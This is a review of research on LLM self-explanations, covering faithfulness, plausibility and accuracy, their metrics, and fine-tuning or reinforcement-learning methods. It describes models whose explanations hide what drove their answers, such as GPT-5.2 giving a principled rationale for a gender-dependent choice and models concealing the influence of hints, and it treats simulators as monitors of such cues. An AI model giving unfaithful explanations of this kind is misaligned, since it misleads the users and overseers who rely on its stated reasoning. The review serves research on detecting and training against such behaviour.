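# Tradeoffs among faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy in trained self-explanations

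## Faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy, and how each is measured

A self-explanation is a large language model's account, in words, of why it gave an answer. A model that screens patients for heart disease might add that the patient's age mattered most, and a model that solves a sum might write out its steps. Developers can train models to explain themselves better, which can mean more faithfully or more plausibly. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what actually drove the model's answer. Plausibility is how convincing and sensible an explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Training aimed at explanations can also raise or lower accuracy, the share of task questions that the model answers correctly.

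Researchers have to test empirically whether a gain on one of these goals causes a loss on the others. To do so, they need a way to measure each goal and some idea of how training a model on explanations could affect its answers.

### How the goals come apart

Many later papers take the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (NLP is natural language processing). They objected that authors often confused the two. In one of their examples, a separate component of a system learns to write explanations from ones that people wrote. Its explanations will resemble human ones, but nothing ties them to the system's decision. They also imagined a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's real reasoning. They thought a plausible but unfaithful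 explanation might be the worst case in that situation.

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives one example of a plausible but unfaithful explanation and one of a faithful but unhelpful explanation. In the first, a model that has learned from old medical records predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and cites the white blood cell count and serotonin levels. A physician finds this medically sensible and accepts the prediction without checking further, but the model actually relies on the number of days since the patient's last visit or the weekday of the appointment. In the second, a student asks for the value of 5!. The model may have memorized the answer, or may compute it in a way quite unlike human arithmetic. A faithful explanation would describe how the model got the answer, which would not help the student, who needs to see 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120.

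Both of these are thought experiments, but *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) records a real case with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The model had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, and explained that since the numbers were equal, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men. The explanation reads as respectable ethics, but anyone who relied on it would have predicted the second choice wrongly. Across the models in the study, 5 to 15 per cent of explanations misled all five observer models in this way.

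Accuracy is separate from both faithfulness and plausibility. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses the question "Is Rihanna a researcher?" Suppose a model correctly answers no because it classifies her as a singer. An explanation that cites her album sales is then unfaithful, although the answer is right. A model can also give a wrong answer and faithfully explain how it reached it. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore wanted faithfulness tests to exclude answer keys altogether, since explanations of wrong answers should be as testable as explanations of right ones.

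### Reasoning before the answer, explanation after it

A self-explanation can come before the answer or after it, and the order decides how training on the explanation affects accuracy. A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Write *x* for the question, *r* for the reasoning and *y* for the answer. The probability of an answer is then an average over all the lines of reasoning the model might have written:

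$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)$$

*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) treats the reasoning as a hidden variable in this sense. An example with invented numbers shows how this affects training. Suppose a model has two ways of reasoning about a question. It uses the first 60 per cent of the time and then answers correctly with probability 0.9; it uses the second 40 per cent of the time and answers correctly with probability 0.2. Its chance of a correct answer is 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62. If training raises the first way's share to 80 per cent, that chance rises to 0.76, even though training left the step from reasoning to answer unchanged. If training instead favoured the second way, perhaps because it looked more faithful or was easier to read, accuracy would fall.

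A post-hoc explanation, *e*, comes after the answer. The model first produces the answer and then an explanation that depends on it:

$$p(y, e \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\, p(e \mid x, y)$$

Summing over every possible explanation gives back *p*(*y* | *x*), so the explanation has no effect on the answer it accompanies. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes this case with separate parameters for the two factors. If separate networks produce the answer and the explanation, training the explanation network cannot change the answers. A single language model uses the same weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour) for both, so training on *e* can change accuracy, but only as a side effect of changing those shared weights.

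An early experiment, *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), fits this picture, although its networks were tiny by present standards. They had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A network that gave no explanations scored 84.01 per cent, and one that also learned to write an explanation after its label scored virtually the same, 83.96 per cent. When one network wrote an explanation first and a second chose the label from that explanation, accuracy fell to 81.59 per cent in one version and 81.71 per cent in another. However, in a sample that the researchers marked by hand, 50 and 64 per cent of the explanations from these two versions were correct, against about 35 per cent of those written after the label. Part of the accuracy loss probably comes from the design, because the second network never saw the original sentences, whereas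 a model with a chain of thought still has the question in front of it. The explanations were also marked correct by human judgement, which is closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness.

The order of answer and explanation also affects which kinds of faithfulness are possible. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess et al., 2025) distinguishes explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation describes the decision process correctly, from causal faithfulness, where the answer depends on the written reasoning. A post-hoc explanation can have only the explanatory kind. A chain of thought can have both, but coming before the answer guarantees neither. If *p*(*y* | *x*, *r*) is the same whatever the reasoning *r* contains, the reasoning is not causally faithful.

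### How developers train a model to explain

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect inputs together with the outputs they want, and adjust the model's weights to make those outputs more probable. Reinforcement learning doesn't require examples of good behaviour, only a way to score behaviour. The model writes its own outputs, each output receives a score, called the reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less so. In one common variant, Group Relative Policy Optimization, the model writes several responses to the same prompt, and each response counts as good or bad relative to the others.

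For a sum, the reward can come from a program that checks the answer. For qualities that people have to judge, developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, on human judgements and use its scores in place of a person's. Preference optimization means training a model towards responses that people prefer or that a reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a separate reward model. Developers supply pairs of responses to the same input, one chosen and one rejected, and the training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, with a frozen copy of the original model as the baseline.

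Researchers can choose training examples with a faithfulness measure instead of human judgments. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model write several chains of thought for each question and scored them with such a measure. For DPO, they used the highest-scoring chain as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected response. For supervised fine-tuning, they kept only the highest-scoring chain.

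Accuracy can be checked against the same answer key throughout training, since 5! is always 120, but the standard for faithfulness can shift because what drives a model's answers can change as its weights change. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* that an explanation faithful for one model may be unfaithful for another, or for the same model some steps later, so developers cannot prepare a set of correct explanations once and reuse it. They chose reinforcement learning because it computes the reward afresh from the model's current behaviour. Sun and colleagues prepared their examples in advance because their measures take too much computation to run during training.

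### Measuring accuracy and plausibility

Accuracy is the simplest goal to measure because researchers can compare each answer with an answer key. To measure plausibility, they either ask people to rate a model's explanations or compare them with explanations that people gave for the same items.

Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification*, did the second. They asked four open models to classify film reviews as positive or negative and to list the words that supported the verdict, and then compared these lists with the words that human readers had marked. Their score was Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement beyond what chance would produce:

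$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. On English reviews, three of the models scored between 0.53 and 0.60, and the fourth scored 0.32 to 0.35. Brandl and Eberle also tried an attribution method, which traces the model's output back through the network to the input words. Its word lists agreed at most slightly with the human ones, which made them far less plausible than the self-explanations. But the two did about equally well on a common test of faithfulness, which hides the listed words and measures how far the model's confidence falls. *Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025) likewise found, on three classification tasks, that self-explanations largely agreed with human judgement but did not fully follow the model's decision process.

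Free text is harder to compare, because two people who explain the same answer rarely choose the same words. Camburu and colleagues tried BLEU, which measures the overlap in wording between two texts. Their model's explanations scored 22.40 against human ones, nearly the same as the 22.51 that human explanations scored against each other, but only about a third of the model's explanations were correct. The researchers stopped using BLEU and marked explanations by hand.

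Hand-marking has its own weakness, because the plausibility score depends on the readers as well as the explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical explanation full of technical terms that convinces a lay reader, while a doctor spots its flawed reasoning. People who label hate speech can also disagree about both the label and the reasons for it, depending on their backgrounds and values. Comparing an explanation with a single reference treats one of these views as the standard.

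### The counterfactual test

Researchers cannot look up what drove a model's answer, so they change the input and see how the answer changes. In the counterfactual test, which Pepa Atanasova and colleagues introduced in 2023, researchers ask the model a question, then ask it again with a word inserted. If the answer changes, the inserted word caused the change, and a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention it.

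Siegel and colleagues give two examples from the open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. In the first, a teacher warns her students about their behaviour in a museum, and the model had to decide whether it follows that she is trying to have her class enjoy a field trip. It answered "neutral", but switched to "contradiction" when the word "exultantly" was added before "enjoy", and its explanation mentioned the new word. In the second, an older man sweeps the ground while someone else enters a building, and the model had to decide whether it follows that the man is outdoors. It gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8 per cent. When "greyish" was added before "building", it gave 93.8 per cent to "entailment", meaning that the man is outdoors. Its explanation said only that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, and didn't mention the building's colour, which few people would guess had mattered.

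The original score was the share of answer-changing insertions that the explanations mentioned. A model could get a perfect score by copying the whole input into every explanation. Siegel and colleagues therefore also count the insertions that didn't change the answer. They use phi, the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no variables, which here are whether the insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. For example, if the explanations mention 70 of 100 insertions that changed the answer and 20 of 100 that didn't, phi is about 0.50.

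| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the answer | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Did not change the answer | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

Phi multiplies the two cells where influence and mention agree, subtracts the product of the two where they disagree, and divides by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals:

$$\phi = \frac{70 \times 80 - 30 \times 20}{\sqrt{100 \times 100 \times 90 \times 110}} = \frac{5000}{9950} \approx 0.50$$

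If the model mentions every word, the "mentioned" column becomes 100 and 100, the other column is empty, and the numerator is 100 × 0 − 0 × 100 = 0. (The denominator is also zero, so the correlation is strictly undefined, but Cheah and colleagues count it as zero.) Under the original score, this model would have got 100 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for the model in the table. Mentioning no words also scores zero, as does mentioning words at random. For example, with 70 random mentions in each row, the numerator is 70 × 30 − 30 × 70 = 0. To score above zero, the explanations have to mention influential words more often than harmless ones.

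Phi depends on how common influential insertions are, which matters when comparing results. If explanations mention 70 per cent of influential words and 20 per cent of harmless ones, as in the earlier example, but only 10 insertions in 1,000 change the answer, they mention 7 influential words and 198 harmless ones, and phi drops to about 0.12. Such proportions are realistic, since only 1.4 per cent of insertions changed Qwen's answer on one of the datasets that Siegel and colleagues used. Under these conditions phi favours terse explanations, because they mention fewer harmless words. Their alternative, F-AUROC, combines the two rates across prompts that ask for shorter or longer explanations, and does not depend on how common influential insertions are.

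The test also checks only whether an explanation contains the inserted word or another form of it. A paraphrase therefore counts as a failure to mention the factor, and a bare list of adjectives that includes the word could count as disclosure. The test covers only the factors that researchers thought to insert.

### Other measures, and why all of them are proxies

Researchers have devised many other tests of faithfulness. The main ones work as follows.

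- Early answering: cut the chain of thought short and see whether the answer changes.
- Adding mistakes: put an error into one step, let the model continue from there, and see whether the answer changes.
- Paraphrasing: reword the first part of the reasoning and see whether the answer stays the same, as it should if the meaning carries it.
- Filler tokens: replace the reasoning with dots or other empty symbols and see whether the answer changes.
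- Cue tests: place a hint in the input, such as a user's opinion, and check whether the explanation acknowledges it when it sways the answer.
- Attribution matching: estimate how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, and compare the two.
- Masking: hide the words that an explanation points to and see how far the model's confidence falls.
- Unlearning: remove from the weights the knowledge behind one reasoning step and see whether the answer changes.
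- Simulatability: measure how well an observer who reads the explanation can predict the model's answers to other inputs.

All of these tests are proxies. The true drivers of an answer can't be observed directly, so each test measures something visible and assumes the two are linked. Jacovi and Goldberg traced the tests then in use to three assumptions: that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, that a model treats similar inputs similarly if and only if its reasoning is similar, and that some parts of the input matter more than others, with each contributing independently of the rest. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that none of these assumptions holds for large language models. The same model can answer the same prompt differently on two runs. Removing a comma can change an answer. A model may also still predict a sentiment after every word that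 expressed it has been removed.

Individual tests also have faults. Sun reports evidence that unlearning irrelevant or shuffled text can also shift the unlearning score substantially, and that a chain of thought may omit an influential cue because it is incomplete rather than unfaithful. Critics of the counterfactual test object that it only compares a model's outputs with one another. They argue that it may therefore measure self-consistency without showing that the same internal computation produced both the answer and the explanation.

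Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can help people work with a model without being faithful. For example, a system might highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with it because they could tell from the highlights which answers to trust, but the highlights would not show how the model decided.

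One way to check the proxies is to build cases where the faithful explanation is known. Zaman and Srivastava edit models so that they can pair a faithful explanation with an unfaithful one, then count how often a measure ranks the faithful one higher. This is useful evidence, but Sun cautions that such constructed truths hold for particular tasks and may not carry over. Training data also rely on proxies. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a training set whose "faithful" examples were built with an attribution method because truly faithful ones were not available.

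Jacovi and Goldberg did not expect anyone to find a perfectly faithful explanation, because explanations simplify and so will differ from what the model did on some inputs. They proposed asking how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. Training experiments also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, with a score to raise. But Sun and colleagues found that raising the score on one measure did not reliably raise it on the others, so a reported gain in faithfulness is a gain on the measure the researchers chose and may not carry over to others.

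## Fine-tuning on a model's most faithful reasoning, and the cost in accuracy

In *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to fine-tune models on their own most faithful chains of thought. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three sets of questions: AQuA (algebra word problems), LogiQA (logical reasoning) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). Faithfulness rose a little in some cases and not in others, and they reported a drop in accuracy of about 20 per cent on TruthfulQA. Results in the paper's appendix suggest that something other than a gain in faithfulness caused this drop.

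### The early-answering measure

Ley and colleagues scored each chain of thought by early answering, a test from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The model first writes its reasoning and gives an answer. The researchers then make it answer immediately with none of that reasoning, with only the first step, with the first two steps, and so on. If the model gives the same answer when most of the reasoning is missing, the missing steps probably did little to produce that answer.

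Lanham and colleagues counted how often the early answers matched the final one across a whole dataset. To choose individual training examples, Ley and colleagues needed a score for each chain, so they used the probability that the model gave to its final answer at each cut. They plotted this probability against the fraction of the reasoning shown and took the area over the curve. If the chain has *n* steps and *p*ₖ is the probability after *k* of them, joining the points with straight lines gives:

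$$\text{AOC} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{p_{k-1} + p_k}{2}$$

In an example with invented probabilities, a model asked what 5! equals gives 120 a probability of 0.2 with no reasoning, 0.3 after writing out the product, 0.9 after multiplying, and 1 at the end. Its area over the curve is 0.4. A model that has memorized the answer might start at 0.95, stay there after the first step, and reach 1 after the second, for an area of 0.025.

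A high score therefore means that the answer depends on the written steps. This is causal faithfulness, which Lanham and colleagues said doesn't guarantee explanatory faithfulness. They also said that reasoning with a low score could still be faithful. The second model, for example, might have multiplied the numbers internally using the same steps it then wrote down.

### Four ways of choosing the examples

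Ley and colleagues built their training sets by combining two choices. For each question, they either generated one chain of thought without randomness or sampled ten and kept the one with the highest score. They then included either every question or only those with the highest-scoring chains.

| | Every question | Highest-scoring questions |
|---|---|---|
| One chain per question | All | Top |
| Best of ten chains per question | All, best of ten | Top, best of ten |

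They also made a version of each set with only the chains that had correct answers. For comparison, they tested the untuned model and a model fine-tuned on questions with answers from the answer key. The table gives accuracy in per cent, followed by the early-answering score.

| Training set | GPT-3.5, AQuA | GPT-3.5, LogiQA | GPT-3.5, TruthfulQA | Llama, AQuA | Llama, LogiQA | Llama, TruthfulQA |
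|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 60 / 0.64 | 47 / 0.40 | 64 / 0.30 | 43 / 0.61 | 38 / 0.41 | 56 / 0.23 |
| Answer key | 60 / 0.65 | 38 / 0.38 | 83 / 0.35 | 43 / 0.68 | 44 / 0.65 | 75 / 0.23 |
| All | 57 / 0.62 | 46 / 0.49 | 65 / 0.29 | 45 / 0.62 | 42 / 0.48 | 51 / 0.27 |
| Top | 58 / 0.62 | 43 / 0.51 | 63 / 0.32 | 43 / 0.63 | 45 / 0.44 | 55 / 0.31 |
| All, best of ten | 61 / 0.66 | 45 / 0.48 | 61 / 0.36 | 50 / 0.67 | 43 / 0.45 | 53 / 0.28 |
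| Top, best of ten | 58 / 0.64 | 45 / 0.51 | 62 / 0.35 | 39 / 0.61 | 40 / 0.44 | 50 / 0.27 |
| Top, correct only | 63 / 0.64 | 43 / 0.44 | 64 / 0.33 | 54 / 0.62 | 40 / 0.43 | 54 / 0.29 |
| Top, best of ten, correct only | 59 / 0.64 | 49 / 0.48 | 63 / 0.34 | 50 / 0.62 | 39 / 0.44 | 61 / 0.27 |

The margins of error are about 5 points for accuracy, consistent with a test of roughly 100 questions, and 0.01 to 0.03 for the early-answering score. Many differences in the table are therefore too small to interpret.

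### Where the 20-point drop comes from

On TruthfulQA, Llama scored 75 per cent after training on the answer key and 55 per cent after training on its top-scoring chains. GPT-3.5 scored 83 and 63 per cent. Both models dropped 20 percentage points, or about a quarter in relative terms.

But this comparison is with a model trained on the answer key. Compared with the untuned models, each model's accuracy fell by only 1 point, from 56 to 55 per cent and from 64 to 63. Training on all of a model's own chains, without selecting for faithfulness, left it nearly as far behind the model trained on the answer key, with Llama scoring 51 per cent and GPT-3.5 65 per cent. This is probably because the answer key corrected the models' misconceptions, while their own chains repeated them. Keeping only the chains with correct answers wouldn't help much, since these come from questions the model could already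 answer.

Comparing "top" with "all" is the fairest test of selection, because both sets consist of the model's own reasoning. This matters because fine-tuning can reduce accuracy and faithfulness whatever its goal. In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) fine-tuned models on ordinary medical, mathematical and common-sense questions, mostly without any reasoning in the training data. Accuracy with a chain of thought often fell, more in Llama-3-8B-Instruct than in GPT-4. The smaller models' reasoning also tended to become less faithful when the training data called for little reasoning.

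Training only on the questions ranked highest for faithfulness, instead of on all of them, lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points across both models, the three datasets and both ways of generating chains. It did not raise the average early-answering score, a measure of faithfulness.

GPT-3.5's largest gain in the score was on LogiQA, from 0.40 to 0.51, but training on all the chains was enough to raise it to 0.49. On the same dataset, Llama's highest score, 0.65, came after training on the answer key, which contained no reasoning.

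Ley and colleagues found a better balance when they trained only on chains with correct answers. The improvement was clearest on AQuA, where accuracy rose from 43 to 54 per cent for Llama's top chains and from 58 to 63 per cent for GPT-3.5's. Across all 24 pairs of training sets with and without this filter, though, accuracy rose by about 2 points on average and the early-answering score fell by about 0.02. The filter mostly traded some faithfulness for accuracy, but it improved the balance between them in a few cases.

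### Does the measure pick out questions the model finds hard?

Early answering might produce a tradeoff between faithfulness and accuracy by itself, because it gives a low faithfulness score to a model that can answer a question without reasoning. Ley and colleagues noticed this with GPT-4, which they could test only by putting examples in its prompt. GPT-4 answered TruthfulQA questions just as accurately without a chain of thought, so it scored low on faithfulness "by definition".

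The same pattern appears in Lanham and colleagues' results for eight tasks. Their model scored 0.44 on AQuA, where it got 28 per cent of questions right without reasoning, and 0.02 on a set of easy science questions, where it got 96 per cent right. The other six tasks fall between these two, and the score falls almost steadily as accuracy without reasoning rises. They suggested that the model may rely more on its reasoning when it can't do the task without it.

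*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) examined a simpler measure that Lanham and colleagues had used as a substitute for early answering because it needs less computation. The measure is how often a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought, with a high rate taken as a sign of unfaithfulness. Bentham and colleagues computed it for three families of open models on the same eight tasks. At first it had almost no relation to accuracy (*R*² = 0.025, meaning that a linear fit on accuracy explains 2.5 per cent of its variation).

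They then found that some small models tended to pick the same letter, such as A, whatever the question. These models gave the same answer with and without reasoning and so looked unfaithful, although they were only guessing badly. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the answer options and counted how often the model still chose the same letter:

$$\text{normalized unfaithfulness} = \frac{\text{rate of same answer with and without reasoning}}{\text{rate of same letter after shuffling the options}}$$

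After this correction, *R*² rose to 0.74. The more accurate a model was on a task, the less faithful it appeared. Bentham and colleagues suggested that capable models may hold the knowledge in their weights and use it without writing it out. They didn't accept that a better model must give less faithful reasoning, and they warned against using the rate of changed answers as a measure of faithfulness.

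Their correlation compares models and tasks, while Ley and colleagues chose among the chains of a single model. The more recent *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) examines individual chains of thought that human annotators had labelled faithful or unfaithful. It uses a close relative of early answering, which deletes one step at a time and measures how far the probability of the answer moves. Chains labelled faithful that had correct answers scored lowest, averaging 0.230, compared with 0.371 for faithful chains with wrong answers and about 0.40 for unfaithful chains, whether the answer was right or wrong.

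A faithful chain outscored an unfaithful one only 35 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50. A variant that tracks the answer as each reasoning step is added reached 37 per cent. Angdembay and colleagues explain that a model that has really solved a problem can work out a missing step again, whereas a rationalization built around a given answer fails without it. The faithfulness labels are open to doubt, because the annotators could probably see whether the answers were correct, and Jacovi and Goldberg would deny that people can judge faithfulness at all. But the link between the score and wrong answers doesn't depend on those labels.

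The following account of fine-tuning is an inference. If the highest-scoring chains come mostly from questions that the model can't answer unaided, a training set made of them will contain harder questions and more wrong answers. Training on that set could then lower the model's accuracy, even if faithful reasoning itself does not. In that case, training on only the questions with the highest-scoring chains should give lower accuracy than training on all questions, and keeping only correct answers should remove the difference.

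Ley and colleagues' results give this explanation some support. Choosing the top questions leads to an average loss of 1.5 points, but a gain of about 1 point when all the answers are correct. The tests are so small, however, that either figure could be off by about 2 points, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

Prompting experiments with GPT-4 give some evidence that favouring faithful reasoning does reduce accuracy, though they involved no training. With examples drawn from all the questions, GPT-4 scored 93 per cent on TruthfulQA and 0.04 for faithfulness. With the most faithful examples, it scored 81 per cent and 0.09. Restricting those examples to ones with correct answers raised accuracy only to 84 per cent, so wrong answers in the prompt can't explain the whole loss.

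### Training that does not select questions by faithfulness

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, instead fine-tune on every question that the model answers correctly and put faithfulness into the training objective. A separate language model reads each solution and marks each step's support, the smallest set of earlier steps from which it follows. If step 4 follows from steps 1 and 3, for example, step 2 is not part of its support. Liu and colleagues measure unfaithfulness by how much the model's predictions depend on earlier steps outside the support, as a share of their total dependence on earlier steps.

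They start from rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which the model writes a solution to each question, the researchers discard the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest. The usual objective makes each step more probable given all the steps before it. Liu and colleagues add a second term that makes each step more probable given only its support:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[(1-\alpha)\log p_\theta^{F}(\tau \mid q) + \alpha \log p_\theta^{H}(\tau \mid q)\right]$$

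Here *q* is the question and *τ* is the solution, including the answer. The probability *p*ᶠ is conditioned on all earlier steps, and *p*ᴴ on only the supporting ones. The weight *α* lies between 0 and 1. In the example, the second term trains the model to write step 4 with step 2 hidden, so that it learns not to rely on step 2.

This score has an advantage over early answering because Liu and colleagues found no consistent relation between the score and whether answers were correct. It also responded to a planted influence. When they privately gave a model an answer, said that an expert agreed with it, and told the model not to mention this, the unfaithfulness of the answer step rose from 3.1 to 5.0 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems.

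The fine-tuning test used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, on MATH and the harder Omni-MATH-2. One version of the training also removed steps that didn't lead to the answer.

| Training | MATH accuracy | MATH unfaithfulness | Omni-MATH-2 accuracy | Omni-MATH-2 unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 17.3% | 34.3% | 22.1% |
| Standard | 78.2% | 19.8% | 35.9% | 22.1% |
| With faithfulness term | 78.5% | 19.7% | 35.9% | 21.8% |
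| With faithfulness term and unused steps removed | 78.8% | 18.3% | 35.9% | 20.9% |

Accuracy did not fall. But the faithfulness term alone barely changed unfaithfulness compared with standard training, and on MATH all three trained models were less faithful than the original. Liu and colleagues call the gains relatively modest. Also removing unused steps reduced unfaithfulness further and, compared with standard training, shortened the reasoning from 641 to 616 tokens (words or pieces of words) on MATH and from 1,178 to 1,118 on Omni-MATH-2. This experiment shows that a small gain in faithfulness can come without a loss of accuracy, but not how a large gain would affect accuracy.

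Stronger training has lowered accuracy in some experiments but not in others. Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, used reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that other models could continue to the same answer. Without a reward for correctness, Qwen3-14B's early-answering scores rose by 0.054 on average across four benchmarks, while its accuracy fell by 3.2 points. They didn't choose training questions by faithfulness score, so such selection can't explain the loss. Accuracy also fell slightly in counterfactual simulation training, which rewards reasoning that lets an observer predict the model's answers. It held steady in experiments that trained only post-hoc explanations.

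Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, kept the reward for correct answers unchanged but let only the token positions in the chain of thought contribute directly to the weight updates. Trained this way, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was as accurate on mathematics problems as after ordinary reinforcement learning. It also followed wrong hints about as often, but its reasoning continued to reveal their influence, whereas under ordinary training the reasoning revealed it less and less.

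## Rewarding reasoning that lets an observer predict the model's answers

Early answering tests whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. Another approach tests whether the reasoning helps an observer predict the model's answers. The observer sees the model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to a related question, once without the model's explanation and once with it. If the explanation improves the prediction, it contains information about how the model decides. This property, called simulatability, is convenient as a training reward because the prediction can be checked against the model's real answer to the second question.

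### How much untrained explanations help

Mayne and colleagues measured simulatability for 18 models that had no special training in explaining themselves. They used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on health, business and ethics. In a typical pair, two patients differ in one or two features, such as age and cholesterol. Five other language models predicted the second answer, with and without the explanation of the first. The resulting score, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

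$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If the predictors are right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 79 per cent with them, they gain 9 of a possible 30 points, so NSG is 0.30. A negative value means the explanations made their predictions less accurate.

Every model's explanations helped the observer, with NSG ranging from 11 to 37 per cent, or about 4 to 11 points of accuracy. NSG averaged 43 per cent on a diabetes dataset but only 6 per cent on moral dilemmas like the one with the car. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable because a model's answers can vary from run to run, but Qwen3-32B scored 36 per cent when it could have scored up to 78 per cent despite this variation.

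Much of the benefit didn't depend on the model explaining itself. Mayne and colleagues also gave the predictors explanations by models from other families that had chosen the same answer. NSG fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points, from 30–36 per cent to 28–33 per cent. They take the difference as evidence that models have information about themselves that other models lack. Still, sensible explanations from another strong model could provide about nine-tenths of the gain, so a high NSG may partly reflect plausibility.

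Explanations also help people predict a model's answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked participants to predict how a "robot" (GPT-4) would answer variations on yes-or-no questions of general knowledge. Participants did better when they saw its explanations, as did two language models given the same task. The weaker model gained about 30 points of accuracy and the stronger one about 15, since the stronger one already predicted well without explanations. Post-hoc explanations were at least as useful as chains of thought.

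The benefit can disappear on messier material. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent look for odd behaviour in models' responses, mostly to real user prompts, and edit the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Observers had to predict the effects of edits like this one, and explanations from two untrained Qwen models did not help them.

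### The five steps of Counterfactual Simulation Training

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) turns simulatability into a training method. The experiments mainly use two large open models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B-A22B, and questions with two answer options. The method has five steps.

1. Make a pair of questions. In a cue pair, the original question contains a cue, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, and the counterfactual question is the same without the cue. In a general pair, a language model writes a related question. It might ask which organisms appear last after a forest fire instead of which appear first.
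2. Run the model on both questions. For general pairs, the model answers the original question 16 times, so that there are several chains of thought to choose from. For cue pairs, it answers once.
3. Have a second language model, the simulator, read the original question, the reasoning and the answer, and predict the answer to the counterfactual question. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful. The simulator also makes a prediction without the reasoning, which shows whether the reasoning helped or misled it.
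4. Rewrite the reasoning that failed. An untrained copy of the model tries up to ten times to produce a version that lets the simulator predict correctly. It has to keep the original answer.
5. Train the model on the good and bad examples, then repeat from the second step.

Rewriting succeeds for nearly all cue pairs but for at most 70 to 80 per cent of general pairs. It greatly increases the supply of good training examples. If 80 per cent of the first chains are faithful and the rewriter repairs 90 per cent of the rest, 98 per cent of the questions have a good example.

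The loss, which training tries to reduce, has one term for good examples and one for bad:

$$L = -R \log p(r^+, y^+ \mid x) \;-\; \lambda R \log\left(1 - p(r^-, y^- \mid x) + \epsilon\right)$$

Here *x* is the question, *r*⁺ and *y*⁺ are the reasoning and answer of a good example, and *r*⁻ and *y*⁻ are those of a bad one. The first term shrinks as the good example becomes more probable, and the second as the bad one becomes less probable. Hase and Potts set *λ* to 0.4, so the bad examples count for less. For instance, if both examples have a probability of 0.5 and *R* = 1, the good one adds 0.69 to the loss and the bad one 0.28. The weight *R* rises to 5 when the reasoning determined whether the prediction was right or wrong. The tiny constant *ε* keeps the logarithm finite.

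For cue pairs, predicting that the answer would change without the cue amounts to reporting that the cue swayed the model. The simulator then works as a monitor, and Hase and Potts score it by G-mean, which combines recall (the share of swayed answers that it catches) with specificity (the share of unswayed answers that it leaves alone):

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}}$$

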